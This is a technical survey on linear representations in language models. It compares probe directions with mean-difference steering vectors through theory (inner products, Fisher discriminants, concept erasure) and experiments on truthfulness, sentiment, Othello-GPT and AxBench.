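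If hidden states change from h to Ah for some invertible matrix A, steering vectors change from v to Av and probes from w to (A⁻¹)ᵀw. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule, except sending everything to zero, converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all such changes. An inner product provides a rule, but choosing one is an additional assumption. A researcher who reports that the same direction both detects and induces a concept has therefore already chosen an inner product, usually the ordinary dot product and usually without mentioning it.

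When the coordinates of the activation space change, the mean difference Δμ changes the same way a steering vector does. Adding it therefore has the same effect in any coordinates, but its readings as a probe depend on the coordinates the model happens to have. With PCA, the direction itself depends on the coordinates, because stretching one axis can change which direction has the most variance.

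In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe to a hidden state a "type mismatch". They also point out a gap in the 2023 result, which is that keeping certain log-odds fixed doesn't keep the probabilities fixed. For example, after "He is my", a good male→female intervention would move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". But a vector chosen to preserve the odds within particular pairs of words can still make "friend" more likely.

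Their remedy, dual steering, moves the hidden state in small steps. Each step is essentially the probe multiplied by the inverse covariance of the word vectors, with every word weighted by its current probability. The 2023 formula used one matrix for all contexts, whereas this matrix changes with the context and as the hidden state moves. They prove that the exact version of the method reaches a given probe score with the least possible change in the next-word distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The method also disturbs other concepts as little as possible if the target concept's probability factors out cleanly from the rest.

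In one example, Gemma-3-4B had to predict the next word after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding a probe vector for third-person verbs gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering also preserved unrelated predictions better across the other concepts tested. Adding a fixed vector therefore only approximates the best intervention, even in the one layer where the theory is exact.

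### Why training might produce directions

All of this assumes that concepts have directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give two arguments that next-word prediction itself encourages models to represent concepts as directions. In their simplified model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each next word, and the context settles some of these concepts and leaves the others open.

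The simpler argument concerns contexts that leave a concept such as gender open. Suppose the model has learnt that gender has the same odds in all of these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. Then the vectors "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context. Any difference between the two vectors is therefore orthogonal to all of these hidden states, so the vectors are equal within the space the hidden states span. The odds are constant if gender is independent of all other concepts, which is a strong assumption for real text.

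The other argument does not require that condition and applies to contexts that determine the gender. There the wrong word has a true probability of zero, so the ideal log-odds are infinite and the difference between the two word vectors keeps growing during training. With this kind of loss, gradient descent is known to turn the difference towards the direction that separates masculine from feminine contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the differences for all the word pairs end up pointing the same way. The proof covers only a small part of training, with two contexts whose hidden states stay fixed. But in simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that linear structure emerged even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random.

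Jiang and colleagues conclude that the structure doesn't depend on the architecture, while Saurez and colleagues consider a linear readout essential. They disagree less than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues' model also has a linear readout, computing its output from dot products between hidden states and word vectors.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that gradient descent tends to put independent concepts nearly at right angles under the ordinary dot product. This is the most direct explanation of why a direction that detects a concept can also steer well. If the angles were exactly right angles, the ordinary dot product would be a causal inner product and every probe would be its own steering vector. In the four-word example, if the French probe were (0, 1), then (1, 0) would be the right direction for both detecting and steering.

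Such a theory doesn't explain why some concepts have a linear form and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied factual relations such as country–capital in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a model with public training data. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map from the hidden state of the subject ("France") to the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and counted how often this made the model name the intended new object.

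The success of these edits correlated more strongly with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in training (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training this happened. With only three models, Merullo and colleagues can't determine whether size explains the different thresholds. Although a map for a whole relation is more complex than a single direction, the result suggests that linear methods will work better on concepts that are common in the training data.

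### Othello-GPT

The clearest example of both detecting and inducing a concept is Othello-GPT, a small transformer introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without receiving the board or the rules. In Othello, players place black and white discs and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose. Nonlinear probes, but not linear ones, recovered the board from the model's hidden states.

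In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made linear probes work by changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. This raised the probes' accuracy from 75% at best to 99% by the middle of the network. Nonlinear probes had reached 98.7% with the old labels. Black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its direction every turn, which a fixed w can't do.

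Nanda and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe directions themselves to the hidden states. For example, they added the "mine" direction for a square to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, across 1,000 positions.

| Change to the board | Average errors without steering | Average errors after adding the probe direction |
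|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is much stronger evidence than a sample of steered text. Flipping one disc can make distant squares legal or illegal, so the model has to combine the change with the rest of the board to predict the legal moves correctly. A vector that only made certain moves more likely could not produce correct predictions across 1,000 positions.

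The intervention required adding the vector at enough layers. One explanation Nanda and colleagues offer is that information from earlier layers remains in the running sum. They also found that, from about midgame, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, apparently by a simpler method. Steering still worked in that phase, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

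Later work suggests that other networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The separate directions may themselves be built from more basic units. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) approximately reconstructs the 192 probe directions, three for each of the 64 squares, from a more structured set of components.

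Othello-GPT also shows that a researcher can easily miss a direction by looking for the wrong concept. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so "mine" is obviously the natural label in hindsight, but nobody could have known that in advance. Researchers have no comparable set of rules for checking their labels for honesty or happiness.

### From the last layer to the middle ones

How much of the theory carries over to ordinary steering depends partly on the strength of the evidence for the causal inner product. Park and colleagues showed that separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly at right angles under this inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears "practically everywhere", including places where it should not. Lee and colleagues describe related work in which random concepts were also nearly at right angles.

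Cosines near zero are expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. Transforming the space by the inverse covariance can also make random vectors nearly orthogonal, even when the concepts are not separable. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that the inner product captures anything about meaning. Park and colleagues' results do contain some structure that chance wouldn't produce. For instance, the capitalisation direction overlaps with most of the language-pair directions, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

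If most concepts are nearly orthogonal to the target by chance, adding the plain probe to steer the model will hardly change them, even without a special inner product. Steering can still change the few concepts that do overlap with the target, so the choice of inner product needs to be tested on those.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last hidden state. Park and colleagues note that they do not address the intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against using either result to justify claims about those layers. Yet linear methods are most useful in the middle layers. In the studies of sentiment and toxicity that Lee and colleagues review, both probing and steering worked best there and declined towards the end of the network. In the last layer, steering can only change the odds of the next word directly,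 because no later layers remain to process the change.

The general argument about writing and reading along a direction still applies in the middle of the network, and it clearly holds in Othello-GPT, but the exact formula does not carry over. A middle layer has no single list of word vectors whose covariance would convert a probe into a steering vector. Many attention heads and feed-forward networks read its hidden state, each through its own matrices, and a clean steering vector would have to leave all the unrelated readings unchanged. The only covariance researchers can easily measure there is that of the hidden states.

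## Why the best detector and the best steering vector differ

The mean difference Δμ and the covariance of the hidden states determine the best linear detector for a concept. That detector usually points in a different direction from Δμ, the vector that many steering methods add. This may be why the logistic regression probe in Zou and colleagues' comparison was such a poor steering vector.

### The best linear detector

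Assume that the hidden states of texts with the concept and of texts without it both follow a normal distribution, with different averages but the same within-class covariance Σ_W. A probe direction w then gives the two groups scores that differ by w·Δμ on average and have a variance of wᵀΣ_W w within each group. The AUROC follows from these two numbers:

AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣ_W w))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best w makes the difference between the groups as large as possible compared with the spread inside them. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio, so one can hold w·Δμ at 1 and minimise the variance. At the minimum, Σ_W w is a multiple of Δμ, which gives

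w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

This is the linear discriminant, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, under the same assumptions, no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

The best detector has the same direction as Δμ only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, meaning that multiplying Δμ by Σ_W changes its length but not its direction. This always holds if Σ_W is spherical, with the same variance in every direction. The directions can differ even if the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated. For example, if two uncorrelated numbers have variances of 1 and 4 and Δμ = (1, 1), the best detector is proportional to (4, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier number.

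Correlations can also make the best detector use a number that carries no information about the concept on its own. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, with Δμ = (1, 0) and a Σ_W that has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. The second number has the same average in both groups, so it can't detect the concept alone. But the best detector is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from Δμ. Its AUROC is 0.88, while scoring with Δμ itself gives 0.76.

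The second number helps because it can be used to estimate the noise in the first. Suppose the average hidden state is (0.5, 0) for texts with the concept and (−0.5, 0) for texts without it. One text without the concept has the hidden state (0.7, 1.2), and one with it has (0, −0.6). Scoring with Δμ gives the first text 0.7 and the second 0, which ranks them in the wrong order. The high second number in the first text suggests that noise has pushed both of its numbers up. The detector corrects for this by subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first, which changes the scores to −0.26 and 0.48 and puts the texts in the right order.

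This correction does not help with steering. Adding a vector of length 1 along w raises the first number by only 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62. If later layers use the second number for something else, lowering it disturbs them without adding any of the concept. The combined change is also unusual, because the two numbers normally rise and fall together. A step of length 1 along w is about 2.1 standard deviations of the ordinary variation in that direction, compared with 1 standard deviation for a step of the same length along Δμ.

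### Filters and patterns

The same problem came up earlier in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on recordings from many channels, often to find where in the brain a signal comes from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a large weight on a channel is no evidence that the channel contains the signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get weights of the same size even though only the first contains the signal.

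Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A linear probe is a filter and Δμ is a pattern. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of the data times the filter:

pattern ∝ Σ_h w

Here Σ_h is the total covariance of the hidden states, computed without the labels, so it includes the difference between the group means. With equally large groups, Σ_h = Σ_W + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ. In the example, Σ_h has rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0), which again points along Δμ.

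In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues mixed a weak signal with a strong distractor and noise, then compared classifier weights with the signal's true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights and 0.76 with one. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers consistently put large weights on a corner of the grid where the signal was absent across 100 datasets, so a significance test on the weights wouldn't have revealed that the signal was absent there.

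Converting a probe into a pattern means multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the hidden states. For steering at the output layer, Park and colleagues instead multiplied the probe by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. The hidden states' covariance describes how they vary from text to text, while the word vectors determine how the model's last step uses a hidden state. The two matrices can therefore turn the same probe into different steering vectors.

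A pattern also describes data recorded without intervention. Haufe and colleagues note that the analysis changes when an experimenter controls brain activity and measures behaviour, as in optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. The experimenter then needs a model of how behaviour depends on brain activity. Activation addition is closer to optogenetics than to recording, so the effect of adding Δμ still depends on how the later layers use the hidden state.

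### From the detector to the mean difference

The detector and the mean difference are the two ends of a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. Adding λI has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance λ to every number in the hidden state. When λ is small, the formula corrects for nearly all the measured correlations. As λ grows, the added noise outweighs them and w_λ turns towards Δμ. In the example, w_λ is proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)).

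| λ | Direction | Angle to Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.84 |
| 3 | (1, −0.2) | 11° | 0.80 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.77 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

Sadeghi and Becker use this family to compare detection with steering. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension of the hidden state. Raw values of λ would be hard to interpret, because τ is about 0.01 in the LLaMA model they study and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model. At λ = τ, the formula weights the measured covariance and a spherical one equally.

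A positive λ is necessary in practice because researchers usually have fewer labelled texts than hidden-state dimensions. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated Σ_W has zero variance in at least 3,098 directions, so it has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the direction of w_λ then approaches that of the part of Δμ that lies in those zero-variance directions. Along it, all training texts with the concept get the same score, and so do all those without it. This separates the training texts perfectly, but new texts will vary along that direction. The limit is therefore no longer Fisher's discriminant, and the best detector on held-out text usually needs a larger λ.

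A ridge probe, which predicts the label by least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w, belongs exactly to this family, and λ is the penalty's strength if the loss is the average squared error. The ridge formula contains Σ_h instead of Σ_W, but the two differ only by a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, which changes the length of w but not its direction.

Logistic regression can give a direction almost anywhere along this range, or outside it. With normal distributions, a shared covariance and unlimited data, it gives Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. With more dimensions than texts, it can separate the training texts perfectly, and as the penalty shrinks to zero, its direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, which may lie outside the range. A very strong penalty keeps w close to 0, where the cross-entropy loss falls fastest along Δμ, so the probe points along the mean difference.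 "The logistic regression direction" may therefore refer to quite different steering vectors in two papers.

The mean difference avoids inverting a covariance matrix, but it is still noisy when estimated from a small number of texts. With 500 texts on each side and 4,096 numbers per activation, the estimation error has an expected squared length of about 16τ, where τ is the average variance per coordinate within each class. If the true difference Δμ is equally long, the estimate will be about 45 degrees off.

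PCA, which Zou and colleagues use for their reading vectors, generally falls outside the family because it picks out high-variance directions, to which the detector gives little weight. In the example, PCA on differences between random unlabelled pairs would return roughly (1, 0.86), ignoring Zou and colleagues' scaling step. This direction is 41 degrees from Δμ, on the opposite side from the detector, and its AUROC is only 0.66. Closely matched pairs bring PCA nearer to Δμ, but with few pairs it is prone to the chance errors that Zou and colleagues saw.

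### Erasing a concept

Research on concept erasure also illustrates the different roles of w and Δμ. Concept erasure aims to edit hidden states so that a classifier can no longer recover a concept such as gender, while changing everything else as little as possible.

Removing the component along the best detector does not fully achieve this. In the example, it leaves a difference of about 0.62 between the groups' averages, and a new probe trained on what remains reaches an AUROC of 0.63. Some earlier methods therefore removed several directions in turn. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, as an adversarial game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection trained to prevent this.

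*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and co-authors, replaced the search with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average hidden state. If the averages are equal, any linear score also has the same average in both groups, and with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss. If the averages differ by Δμ, moving the classifier's weights slightly from w = 0 along Δμ reduces the cross-entropy. So a successful eraser has to remove Δμ, whatever the covariance.

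For a concept with two groups, the least disruptive linear eraser that doesn't know the label is

h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the average of all hidden states and w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ (if Σ_W has an inverse). The formula uses both vectors, measuring the concept with w and subtracting it along Δμ. In the example it replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second, its best guess at the noise, so (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1). Simply setting the first number to zero would also make the averages equal, but with an average squared change of 1.25 instead of 0.61.

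The eraser uses the covariance only to estimate how much of the concept each hidden state contains. In a later post, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, derived the smallest edit for cases where the label is known. When the two groups are equally large, this edit subtracts ½Δμ from the hidden state of every text with the concept and adds ½Δμ to that of every text without it, so it doesn't use Σ_W. EleutherAI warns that this version can make the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover, because the edit depends on the label.

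*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. The theorem covers convex losses, while AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. For example, if every text without the concept scores 0, while nine in ten texts with it score 1 and the tenth scores −9, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

### The worst-case argument for the mean difference

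Erasure prevents outside classifiers from detecting a concept, whereas steering works only if the model itself responds to the added vector. Usually nobody knows how the model extracts the concept from its activations. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, Nora Belrose argued that this uncertainty is a reason to steer with the mean difference.

The argument assumes that the model computes a linear readout, β·h plus a constant, with β unknown. The readout need not match the researcher's labels exactly. Labels for truth, for instance, may reflect human misconceptions, and the model may use a related concept of its own. The readout only has to predict the labels better than a constant guess would, under a convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct side.

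1. Any such readout has β·Δμ > 0. If its average score were no higher for texts with the concept, a constant would predict the labels at least as well.
2. Conversely, every β with β·Δμ > 0 meets the requirement after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of constant. Its component at right angles to Δμ can therefore point anywhere.
3. Adding a vector u of length 1 changes the readout by β·u. If u isn't parallel to Δμ, some permitted β will respond in the wrong direction. Only u = Δμ/‖Δμ‖ raises every permitted readout.

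The running example has room for very different readouts, all of them better than chance at predicting the labels.

| Model's readout β | AUROC of the readout | Effect of one unit along Δμ | Effect of one unit along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 0.78 |
| (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 1 | 1.28 |
| (1, 2) | 0.60 | 1 | −0.47 |

With the last readout, steering along the best detector, w, would reduce the concept. But if the model's readout is the best detector, as in the middle row, steering along w works better than steering along Δμ. Belrose acknowledges that the problem is trivial once β is known, because the best push of a given length is then along β. So the theorem makes Δμ the safe choice for someone who knows almost nothing about the readout, but it doesn't show that Δμ steers best in any particular model.

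The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the effect, not a minimum size, because β may be nearly orthogonal to Δμ. The readouts it allows include ones that barely predict the labels, and a trained model may well use a better one. The theorem doesn't apply if the later layers read the concept nonlinearly. However, its result holds for any choice of inner product, since measuring the length of the push differently would rescale the vector but leave Δμ as the only safe direction.

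### When the mean difference carries too much

The worst-case argument leaves out side effects. Δμ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including topic, style and length. Haufe and colleagues describe the same weakness in patterns, which also reflect any brain process correlated with the one under study. They add that researchers can't tell from data analysis whether the correlation is natural or comes from a badly designed experiment.

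Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately skewed the topics in some of their training data. For ten concepts, they built training sets of equal size, either with a natural mix of topics or with about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. Their steering vector was a variant of the mean difference, the mean for the target concept minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, and its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583, so the extra topic content probably caused most of the loss.

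They also repaired the vector without topic labels, by keeping only the part of it in directions where the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts. This reduced its cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543. Variance information can therefore improve a steering vector, even though applying the full correction used for the best detector can make it worse.

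A larger version of the example shows how both can be true. Add a third number to the hidden state that tracks topic, has a variance of 4 and is uncorrelated with the other two. Suppose skewed data have turned Δμ into (1, 0, 0.5), although only the first number carries the concept. The mean difference is now 27 degrees from the clean direction (1, 0, 0). The best detector gives topic little weight because it varies widely within each group, but it still subtracts the second number and ends up 39 degrees away. At λ = 3, the direction w_λ is 19 degrees away, closer than either the mean difference or the best detector, which are the two ends of the family.

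## What experiments show when directions are tested in both roles

The mathematics alone doesn't determine which direction steers a real model best, so since 2023 several groups have tested probe directions against the mean difference. Each group had to decide how hard to push along each direction. A harder push usually has a larger effect and does more damage, so one direction can outperform another simply because it was pushed harder.

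### Early tests on truthfulness

Two tests from 2023 used early LLaMA models. They are history by now, but later work builds on them.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B answer TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part, each of which adds its own vector to the running sum. They trained a linear probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data, while many others were no better than chance. For every new token, they then added a vector to the output of each of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

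The added vector was either the probe direction or the mean difference between true and false answers. Its strength, α, was measured in standard deviations of the head's output along that direction, and Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each direction.

| Direction | Best α | Truthful × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy | Side effect (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
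| None | – | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Probe | 15 | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. Adding the mean difference raised this score by 11.8 points, and adding the probe direction raised it by 4.3. But the mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text far more, with a KL divergence of 0.27 compared with 0.06 for the probe direction. For small interventions, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so this gap corresponds to an intervention about twice as strong. If the probe direction's gain had doubled along with its strength, it would have reached about 9 points.

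Steering harder along the probe direction would probably not have helped, since α = 15 was already the best value in the search. The mean difference can therefore be used for stronger steering and reaches a higher peak, but it is unclear how much better it is when the side effects are equal.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark extracted directions from statements about cities or numbers, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The prompt gave two labelled examples and a new statement, which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". Adding a direction to the model's activations at the end of a false statement should make the model call it true, and subtracting it at the end of a true statement should do the reverse.

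An effect of 0 means that shifting the activations changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently true as it treats true ones, or true statements as confidently false as it treats false ones. Each cell below gives the effect on false statements, then the effect on true ones.

| Source of the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
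|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

The probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so differences in detection don't explain the differences in steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference steered much more strongly than the logistic regression direction in every row. In LLaMA-2-70B the gap was far smaller, and with the directions from cities, logistic regression was slightly better at making true statements look false.

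Part of the gap comes from the size of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same score on that direction's probe as the average true statement. For the mean difference, the added vector is Δμ itself. For a logistic regression direction w, it is only the part of Δμ that lies along w, which gets shorter as the angle between them grows. At 60 degrees, the added vector is half as long as Δμ and moves the hidden state only a quarter of the way along Δμ.

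This problem doesn't affect comparisons between two mean differences, and one of those comparisons is also surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but it weakened steering in the 13B model, where the mean difference's effect on false statements fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this result.

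### AxBench: 500 concepts and a prompting baseline

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that covers 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, which are open models from Google. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, another language model wrote replies that mention or express it. Each method got 144 training texts per concept, half of them with the concept. Some test texts are meant to mislead the methods by using a related word in a different sense.

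In the detection test, a method scores every token and combines the results into one score per text, and its performance is measured by AUROC. (The paper describes the combined score as the maximum in one place and the mean in another.) In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are the presence of the concept, how well the answer follows the instruction, and fluency.

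The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three numbers, so a single low number reduces it sharply. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
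|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the linear probe did not differ significantly in how well they detected concepts, but the mean difference's steering score was more than twice as high. Detection and steering performance also diverged for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to describe hidden states with a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. When Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoder direction that best detected each concept in the training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

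Prompting steered better than every method that works on hidden states and better than three kinds of fine-tuning, which scored between 0.615 and 0.741. Its lead was larger in the larger model. In the 2B model, ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting. In the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401.

ReFT-r1, also new in this paper, learns one vector for both roles. During training, it uses the vector to take a reading at every token and averages the highest readings. It then adds the vector with that strength and adjusts it to make replies containing the concept more likely. The learned vector detected concepts about as well as the mean difference and steered more than twice as well, so a single vector can be good at both tasks, at least on this benchmark. Training a vector only to make the desired replies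 more likely did not work here, and had the lowest steering score of all the methods, 0.026.

The detection scores deserve some scepticism because most of these concepts are easy to spot from vocabulary. A classifier that only counts the words in each text scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and they acknowledge that such descriptions are biased towards particular words over abstract ideas. Equal scores on an easy detection test don't rule out a difference on a harder one.

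### Steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most careful comparison. They tested 14 members of the family w_λ, ranging from close to the covariance-corrected detector to the mean difference itself. They measured each member's steering effect at the same level of side effects, so that no direction could appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more on unrelated text.

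The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each network. The truthfulness directions came from the answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions, and the sentiment directions from 1,000 Yelp reviews. The test sets were the other questions and another 1,000 reviews. As probes, the directions were applied at the last token of each text. Steering's effect on truthfulness was measured as the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

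Equalising the side effect took four steps.

1. Add the direction to the hidden states at six strengths, each a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length.
2. At each strength, compute K, the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions without and with steering, on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.
3. Set a budget equal to the K that the mean difference causes at one fixed strength.
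4. Estimate every other direction's effect at that budget by interpolating between the two nearest strengths.

The interpolation uses √K, which grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Suppose the budget is 0.0016, and a direction has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.0009 and 0.4 at K = 0.0036. The square roots of these two K values are 0.03 and 0.06. The budget's square root is 0.04, a third of the way between them, so the estimated effect is about 0.27. The real budgets were between 0.0013 and 0.0028, so these were very weak interventions compared with the ones Turner and colleagues used on GPT-2-XL.

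#### What the values of λ mean

Sadeghi and Becker give λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Along an eigenvector of Σ_W with variance e, the component of w_λ is the mean difference's component multiplied by λ/(λ + e), up to a scale factor shared by all the eigenvectors.

| λ | Share kept where the variance is τ | Share kept where the variance is 100τ |
|---|---|---|
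| τ | 50% | 1% |
| 10τ | 91% | 9% |
| 316τ | 99.7% | 76% |
| ∞ (mean difference) | 100% | 100% |

At λ = τ, the direction has lost nearly all of its component along the noisiest eigenvectors. At λ = 10τ, it matches the mean difference along ordinary eigenvectors but still suppresses the noisiest ones. By λ = 316τ, it is close to the mean difference except along eigenvectors with extreme variance.

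#### Where each role worked best

Probing was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference itself had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The ranges in the next table contain every tested λ whose result was within one standard error of the best.

| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | The same, with matched texts |
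|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best probe for truthfulness steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe (at 3τ in LLaMA and Qwen and at τ in Gemma) steered 99 to 111% as strongly as the mean difference.

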